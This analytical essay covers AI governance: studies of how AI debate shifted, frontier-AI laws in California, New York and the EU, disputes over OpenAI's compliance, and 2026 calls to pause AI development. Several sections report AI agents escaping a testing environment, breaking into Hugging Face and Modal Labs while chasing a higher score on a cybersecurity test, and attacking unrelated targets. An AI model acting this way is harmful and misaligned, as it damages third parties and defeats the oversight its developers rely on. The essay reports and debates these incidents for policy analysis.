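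They also compared the reports with a catalogue of AI risks compiled from 65 research documents. Of those documents, 48 per cent discussed the risk that AI systems might pursue goals in conflict with human ones, but none of the state reports did.

Migineishvili and colleagues write that "the possibility of slowing or refusing AI adoption was largely absent" from the reports. They make this remark in their discussion and didn't score the reports on it, so it is unclear how many raised the possibility. The remark is plausible, though, because a committee that has to work out how its state can profit from AI has little reason to discuss refusing it. Eleven of the 18 committees aimed at economic growth, and ten wanted to use AI to improve government services. New Jersey's report warned that the learning curve was "too steep to allow delay", and 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed it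 came from industry.

An objection that is absent from these reports has not necessarily faded, because texts that never contained an objection can't show when people stopped making it. Most of the reports appeared within about two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when fundamental objections should have been prominent if the claimed sequence were right. The absence of these objections may mean that few people made them, or that people made them elsewhere, as happened in Britain, where members of the public questioned the morality of hybrid embryos while policy documents dealt with their legal status.

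### A change of genre

The kinds of document studied explain the European results more simply than a change in the debate does. Statutes contain the language of compliance and ethics guidelines contain ethical principles, whether or not the debate has changed. The four early EU documents were all advisory, while the four later ones were the AI Act and texts about how to follow it. None came from 2021 to 2023, when European institutions were negotiating the Act. Golpayegani and colleagues partly recognise the problem, since they link the early emphasis on ethics to the expert group's purpose and to its texts not being binding.

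Suppose the valley's assembly publishes a pamphlet on the responsible use of roofs, in which 5 per cent of the sentences concern enforcement. Five years later it publishes a by-law and an inspectors' manual, in which the shares are 50 and 70 per cent. A topic model could correctly detect that the average share per document has risen from 5 to 60 per cent, but the farmers may have been saying the same things throughout.

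Europe's replacement of advice with law is a real political change, and "regulatory turn" is a reasonable name for it. But the finding describes what institutions produced, so it isn't direct evidence of the claimed shift in what people argue over.

Another limitation of topic modelling is that it sorts sentences by subject rather than by the kind of claim they make. "The company broke the limit" and "the limit is pointless" would probably end up in the same group, although the first belongs to a dispute about compliance and the second to a dispute about effectiveness.

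Suter and colleagues (2025) studied a single kind of text, parliamentary debates about AI, in the United States, the European Union, Singapore and Switzerland before and after the release of ChatGPT. Golpayegani and colleagues summarise that study and a related one as finding a greater focus on AI literacy and ethical awareness. If that summary is accurate, ethics became more prominent in parliaments over roughly the same years in which it became less prominent in EU documents. A one-sentence summary is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that a change of genre caused much of the decline in the EU documents.

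### A better test

A better test would follow the same kind of text over the years and sort its claims by the four kinds of dispute. Newspaper opinion pages would work well because they appear every year and publish both opponents and supporters of a technology. A researcher would choose the newspapers in advance, draw a random sample of articles about AI from each year and split them into separate claims. Two people would then sort the claims independently, without knowing the dates.

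- "Nobody elected these companies to remake society" is a claim about legitimacy.
- "No one should train a larger model until somebody has shown that it is safe" is about precaution.
- "The required tests are too easy to catch a dangerous model" is about effectiveness.
- "The company released its model without the tests it had promised" is about compliance.

Random coding mistakes tend to make a shift look smaller. If coders confuse the first two kinds of claim with the last two one time in ten, a real fall in legitimacy and precaution claims from 60 to 25 per cent will look like a fall from 58 to 30. Mistakes that change over time are a bigger problem because they can create a false shift. A coder might, for example, assume that "safety" in a recent article must refer to a rule. This is one reason to hide the dates from coders.

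The samples also have to be large enough. With 100 claims from each year, a fall from 60 to 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. With 400 claims from each year, the margin is about 7 points. The researcher would need more than that, because claims from the same article tend to resemble each other.

Editors decide who appears on opinion pages, so it would be useful to repeat the test on responses to government consultations, which are usually open to anyone. One problem with consultations is that their questions can limit the responses. The European Commission's 2020 consultation on the policy paper that preceded the AI Act received 1,216 contributions. According to *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), the Commission especially wanted to know which regulatory options people preferred and how they thought AI affected safety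 and liability rules. Someone who wanted no AI at all would have had to go beyond those questions to say so.

The mix of respondents also varies greatly between consultations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations in three countries. Individuals sent 74 per cent of the 326 American comments and 36 per cent of the 447 that Australia published. Colombia received only 73 responses, 42 of them from academia. Researchers should therefore compare individuals with individuals and companies with companies, so that they don't mistake a change in who responded for a change in the arguments.

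Researchers can also remove objectors when they prepare the data. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 13,698 public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information related to AI. They removed 10,452 as probably too short to contain much substance, and about 80 per cent of those came from individuals. They also removed near-identical letters from organised campaigns, along with some other material, which left 2,664 comments. This suited their study of the evidence that commenters cite. But someone who simply wants a ban may need only two sentences to say so, so a study of disputes would have to keep the short comments.

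### The nearest existing studies

No study appears to have run this test for AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on how people discuss AI as still relatively small, and most existing studies sort texts in other ways. For example, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts news coverage by type of risk and finds existential threats in 9.0 per cent of its European sample and 6.7 per cent of its North American one. An article about an existential threat could be calling for a ban or accusing a company of skipping a safety test, so these figures don't show how common each kind of dispute is.

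Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage of AI and found growing concern about losing control of the technology, as well as hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. This is some evidence that fundamental worries do not simply decline as a technology matures, although AI changed a great deal over those decades.

The closest match is probably *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a qualitative content analysis of opinion articles by prominent contributors to leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s to 2024. The researchers expected to find that the debate had become more concerned with risk and that people outside party politics were leading it. Their preliminary findings support the idea that academics were setting the direction more than politicians were. They didn't sort the articles by the four kinds of dispute, but other researchers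 could do so.

Recoding those articles would also help separate the effect of law from that of maturity. Almost all of them predate August 2024, when the AI Act came into force, and any change in the mix of arguments before that date can't have come from alleged breaches of the Act. It could still have come from anticipation of the Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, so the researcher would need to check whether the arguments began to change before that proposal.

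## How did frontier AI developers come to face rules they can be accused of breaking?

Until 2025, most of the rules on frontier AI safety were promises written by the developers themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed three months later with its Preparedness Framework. Frameworks like these list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. For each one, the company sets a threshold and describes the safeguards it will have in place once a model crosses it.

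At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them. Anyone could accuse a company of breaking its word, but no inspector or judge had the job of deciding whether the accusation was true.

### From promises to duties

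California nearly replaced these promises with law that same year. SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train, would have imposed duties on developers before training began, according to the summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a rule based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He set up a working group of experts instead, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's note *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

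The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would publish information about their safety practices, and outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports would help check it.

California then enacted SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send California summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law firm ZwillGen explains that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases. Developers may not punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

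The enacted law requires less verification than the experts had recommended. An earlier draft required annual audits starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give an AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final version does not require audits. A later Assembly analysis lists other concessions, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and an exemption for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI lobbied against it.

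According to an analysis from the California Legislature, a large developer faces a penalty if it fails to follow its own published framework. California has therefore made developers' promises binding while letting the companies decide most of what to promise.

The European Union wrote more of the rules into the law itself. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes ways to meet these duties.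 Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the Act's enforcement.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 includes annual audits, which California's legislators had dropped.

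| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The 16 companies that signed | Publish a framework; hold back models whose risks exceed its thresholds | May 2024 | None |
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, annual audit | Never; vetoed in September 2024 | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first serious violation |
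| SB 53, California | Frontier developers; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| AI Act, European Union | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Documentation and copyright policy; for the most capable, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | 2 August 2025; Commission can fine from 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
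| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety protocol; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

These laws have not settled the dispute over who has the right to make the rules. SB 53 forbids California's cities and counties to adopt their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, whereas Cambridge, Massachusetts, could set its own conditions for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. The states' authority is also contested. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports, and California opposes such attempts.

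### An argument over two words

An early test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect, and it concerned a rule OpenAI had written itself. The company's Preparedness Framework provides for special safeguards when a model reaches "high" cybersecurity capability, meant to prevent the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards and therefore of breaking the law.

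OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

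Even under OpenAI's reading of the rule, someone had to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

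OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and run the test, and its accusers had no independent way to measure compliance. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, which left the accusation without an official answer.

The dispute arose because SB 53 had created rules that the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking. The technology's maturity can't explain the dispute, because the model was about a week old.

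### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI, mainly over an incident in July when the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, both based on general law that long predates frontier AI.

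California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has confirmed that each case was a cyberattack.

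The other claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge who weighs an activity's dangers against its usefulness is deciding something close to a precaution dispute, so this claim is hard to classify as a compliance dispute, even though the case looks like a simple accusation of lawbreaking.

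Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. The fact that other laboratories have the same problem may be a good argument for an industry-wide rule, but it is a weaker defence against the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own testing, because that charge depends on what the company said and knew.

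No court has ruled on either claim. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, but courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

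General laws also made early compliance disputes possible in biotechnology, such as the 1983 lawsuit over frost-preventing bacteria. California could likewise have sued over deceptive promises without an AI safety law. Attorney General Bonta wanted new restrictions as well as enforcement. He had already joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

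### The Commission's first requests

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose AI models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information before the end of the month. The Commission has not publicly accused any developer of breaking the AI Act's rules for these models.

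Mondaq's legal note *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One, about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, went to developers the Commission did not name. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training material nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. Arab48 instead reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, so it may have merged the two sets.

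A Commission spokesman linked the safety requests to the summer's incidents and said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), an article on the German trade site etailment that relays another outlet's report. A request is only a preliminary step, but a company can be fined for giving false or incomplete answers, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. According to Arab48's report of 11 October, the Commission had not established any violation.

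If penalties follow, the first may well be for missing documents. Anybody can check whether a company has published a summary of its training material, much as an inspector can check whether a fertility clinic has a signed consent form. It is much harder to prove that a developer did too little to prevent a loss of control.

### Changing a promise

A developer can also escape a commitment by rewriting it. In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

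Removing a rule openly is different from breaking it, so this was not a compliance dispute. SB 53 allows developers to revise their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as choosing a safety plan, being honest about it and "changing it as needed". The natural complaint is about effectiveness, because a promise offers little protection if the company can withdraw it just when keeping it becomes expensive. People who think developers should stop until they have adequate safeguards can also object on grounds of precaution, whether or not Anthropic ever promised to stop.

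The change has a reasonable defence. A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful competitors, which would leave the world no safer. Stating this in a policy is also more honest than leaving in place a pledge the company no longer intends to keep. The strength of this defence depends on whether competitors would have followed Anthropic's example, which nobody knows.

NIH also relaxed its own rules, the recombinant DNA guidelines, starting in 1978, but it could cite expert findings on safety and had consulted the public first. Anthropic based its change on competition, which is not evidence that the models had become less dangerous, and it didn't need any outsider's agreement.

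### Can these rules work?

SB 53 enforces each developer's own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. If one developer promises ten safety tests and carries out nine, while another promises three and carries out all three, only the first has committed a violation, although it ran three times as many tests. Publishing the frameworks creates some pressure in the other direction, because customers, employees and journalists can compare them. Finding out which effect is stronger would require following the frameworks over several years.

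Thresholds based on computing power or revenue are fairly easy to check, but a small company with a dangerous model could fall below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and escape most of the law's duties. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend that legislators be able to change the measure itself as well as the number. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely, but someone would have to measure that capability. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on an ability that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure.

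Audits would help with accusations like the Midas Project's, because an outsider with access to OpenAI's records could check which safeguards were in place. They would do less to fix a weak framework. California's abandoned audit would have tested whether a developer had followed its own protocol, so the auditor could have found no fault with the company that promised three tests. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, and *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found a similar limit there: the regime established compliance with procedures but left other mechanisms to correct problems.

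Regulators also need the means to check what companies tell them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 the Commission still depended on developers to volunteer access to their models. OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model. Since August the Commission has been able to demand more, and it is building secure environments to test models itself. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor companies, about one for each company in the larger set of information requests.

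Verification is also weak outside Europe. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had relatively good institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Researchers in Beijing and at the University of Cambridge led the study, a group from Chinese institutions wrote it, and many of its contributors work for technology companies. Because the study measured which arrangements exist, a country could score well with a reporting system that nobody uses.

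At the White House on 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord that relies on the companies even more. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's Elon Musk, who also controls the AI developer xAI, committed to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and the government cannot fine a company for ignoring it.

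An outside auditor with real access could still find problems that a company's staff had missed or kept quiet about. A public promise may also acquire legal force indirectly. In its suit, California treats OpenAI's statements about safety as potentially deceptive business practices, and a prosecutor could try to make the same claim against a company that announced controls it did not have. But "robust" is vague, and a company accused of having weak controls can dispute its meaning. The accord would be easier to enforce, in court or through press coverage, if it named particular tests and dates.

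In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that SB 53, a law it had once opposed, should go further (Fortune, 2026). An expert quoted in the article thought the request might be partly sincere but warned that stricter rules could also obstruct OpenAI's competitors. Geels and Penna's lifecycle model of industries under pressure predicts this sort of change, since a company that has already paid for compliance gains when its rivals have to pay as well. A stricter law could still work even if OpenAI wants it partly for competitive reasons.

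### Compliance and the right to decide

A developer could obey every one of these laws and still be asked who gave it the right to build such systems. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the fullest argument for treating legal compliance and legitimacy separately. His *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to some power, that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. A legitimacy dispute is a broader idea, since it can continue among a minority after most people have accepted a technology.

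Abiri points out that AI systems already exercise a kind of authority, for instance when they rank news or filter job applicants. People subject to authority care whether its decisions are accurate, but they also want to know who made the rules, why, and how to challenge them, and they can't learn this from a safety audit. His main example is social media, which made it far easier to publish and organise, yet faced growing anger that a few companies controlled what people could say and see. Meta, the owner of Facebook, responded by creating an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions roughly as a court would. Abiri thinks such a body can justify how a company uses its power but cannot explain why the company should have it.

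The best reply is that obeying a public law differs from obeying a company's own code. Elected representatives passed SB 53 and the AI Act when they could have passed a ban, so they arguably permitted developers to build frontier AI on certain conditions. Abiri accepts part of this, since he wants binding public law to constrain the companies and believes that rules made in recognised institutions can help people accept authority. The European surveys on stem-cell research offer some support for this reply, because much of the approval they found depended on regulation.

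The strength of this reply depends on the law. European legislators set the main duties themselves. California's legislators required each developer to have a framework but left most of its content to the developer, so the public's representatives wrote only part of the rule. Because the California law lets OpenAI set its own thresholds, it offers little to people who doubt that OpenAI should be making these decisions. Enforcement is also limited. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, the law firm O'Melveny notes, but a group such as the Midas Project can only publish its accusation and hope that he acts.

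Abiri's case also has a gap. If legitimacy is a belief that people hold, then whether compliance produces it is an empirical question, and the example of social media does not answer it. Billions of people kept using the platforms while complaining about them, which may mean that they accepted the companies' authority or only that they had no alternative.

Gaikwad and colleagues raise nearly the opposite concern, that visible rules might win public trust before people have any means of protecting themselves. They call this "legitimacy before protection". To study how North Carolina governs the AI that its own agencies use, they interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and read 49 documents from 19 states. North Carolina already had binding duties that made its AI systems visible to officials, but the procedures for citizens to challenge AI-influenced decisions were still only advisory.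 The researchers present their concern as a risk to test, and they did not study frontier developers. But the same thing could happen where companies publish impressive safety frameworks that few outsiders can check.

Surveys could help to show which concern is better founded. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 1,500 Californians in which 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. The poll took place before SB 53 and before anyone had accused a developer of violating it. A new poll would also need to ask whether people think the companies obey the law and whether they think the companies should be making these decisions at all. If many people said that the companies obey the law but should not be making these decisions, Abiri would be right that compliance is not enough.

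## Have calls to pause or slow frontier AI faded?

The new laws gave critics of frontier AI companies specific violations to allege. If the claimed shift held, people who want the companies to slow down or stop should have become less prominent as those laws arrived. But in the summer of 2026, more than a thousand of the companies' employees signed an appeal about slowing AI. They asked for less than earlier campaigners had, though this was unclear from some headlines.

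### Ban, pause, slower pace or brake

"Pause" and "slowdown" can refer to at least four requests, which are easy to tell apart in the valley with the water-drawing roofs.

- Ban: the assembly forbids coated roofs, either for good or until somebody meets certain conditions.
- Pause: nobody may coat a new roof for six months.
- Slower pace: the company may coat ten roofs a month instead of fifty.
- Capacity to pause: every roof gets a shut-off valve, and the assembly decides in advance who may close the valves.

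A farmer who asks for valves may think the present number of roofs is harmless, but he wants to be able to act if that changes.

The best-known appeal was an open letter to all AI laboratories, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute asked the laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. If they refused, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. No leading laboratory agreed to stop.

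In October 2025 the same institute organised a much shorter statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such systems could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building them. These conditions cover legitimacy as well as precaution, so even a perfect proof of safety would not be enough to lift the ban if most people still didn't want the technology.

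"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of 28 July 2026, asked for the capacity to slow down later. It asked Washington to back work with other countries on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. A researcher who coded only CNN's headline would wrongly record a demand to slow down now.

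Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed that letter and then went further. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models, although this did not mean halting training.

| Appeal | Request | Addressed to | Duration | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories; governments if they refused | At least six months | More than 30,000 signatures, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
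| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban on developing superintelligence | Nobody by name | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | More than 100,000 signatures |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Capacity to slow automated AI development | US government | None stated | 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies by 2 August |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower pace | Companies first, then governments | None fixed; he hoped to gain a year or two | One author, later endorsed by the heads of rival companies |

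The signature totals don't show whether support rose or fell, because anyone could sign the first two appeals but only employees of AI companies could sign the third. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that company founders and chief scientists had come to support a cause that once belonged to AI sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres. Willison (2026) lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories.

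Asking for the ability to slow AI development is easier than asking anyone to slow down, which probably helps explain why the letter attracted so many insiders. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A company can agree with that without changing anything this year. In support of the letter, thezvi argues that companies and governments need time to build tools for slowing AI, so they can't wait until the danger is obvious.

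### What Amodei wanted the time for

Amodei thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could do both, so researchers could learn from them how training goes wrong. He believed that spending an extra year or two on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk.

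His plan had three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already work with embedded supervisors this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

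A supporter of the 2023 letter could reply that waiting has made slowing down much more expensive. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI by July 2026. This is Collingridge's dilemma again. Amodei is probably right that researchers would learn more from a pause now than in 2023, but far more people would stand to lose money.

### A breach with little damage

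On 21 July 2026, a week before the employees' letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. They had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

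The breach drew attention to the issue but did not start the campaign. On 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had called for a mechanism that would let the world pause AI development together, warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day. That was about 86 per cent of the total it had reached by 2 August, which suggests that the organisers already had a network to call on. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording.

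According to Amodei, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He was alarmed because the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar motives could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That figure is a forecast by the head of a competing AI company, and he did not derive it from the losses in July.

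People who accept every fact about the breach can still disagree about the remedy. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto mentions that the year's hacks can be interpreted as the autonomous behaviour of an uncontrollable technology or as negligence across the industry. He thinks the difference has no bearing on whether the danger is real, but it matters for the kind of dispute that follows. If the technology can't be controlled, a company that follows every procedure may still fail, which is an argument for slowing down. If OpenAI was careless, better security and a penalty may be enough. In its November lawsuit, California mostly treated the breach as misconduct, while Amodei treated it as a warning about the whole industry.

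### What the companies stopped, and for how long

Both companies say that they can't safely slow down alone, and a simple game shows why. Suppose that two laboratories each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains 0 and its rival gains 4. Each laboratory then gains more by racing, whether its rival slows down (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0), although both would do better if they slowed down together than if they both raced. Such a laboratory can sincerely ask for a binding agreement and keep racing until it gets one. But a laboratory that expects no agreement can make the same request to look responsible, so actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of its intentions than signatures are.

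| Company | When | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced on 18 August 2026 | Part of its training, for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | The July breach |
| Anthropic | Announced on 31 August 2026 | Outside cybersecurity evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Security and alignment |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
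| Anthropic | Announced on 30 November 2026 | Start of the next model's pretraining, by at least six weeks | Security and alignment; no incident |

In August, OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The following month, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui also mentions that OpenAI had paused new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power, not because of safety concerns.

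OpenAI's second training pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed these before training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses during an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

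In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, by six weeks. This delay was different because no incident had forced it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

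These measures, of six weeks and 11 days, were much smaller than the six-month pause campaigners had requested in 2023. The letter had also asked every laboratory to stop at once, whereas each company chose when to stop and resume. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time they could have used to compete with each other, which no leading laboratory had agreed to do in 2023.

### The case against slowing down

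President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The serious argument for this refusal is that slowing American AI development might only change who builds the most powerful systems. The argument's strength depends on how far ahead American companies are. A six-month pause would leave them two months ahead of China if they now lead by eight months, but two months behind if they lead by four. This assumes that Chinese companies keep their pace, but they might slow down too if part of their progress comes from copying American models.

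Observers disagree about how far China trails the United States. Axios reports fears in American laboratories and Washington that Chinese models are closing the gap, while Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position. Amodei accepts that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore combines his proposal with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

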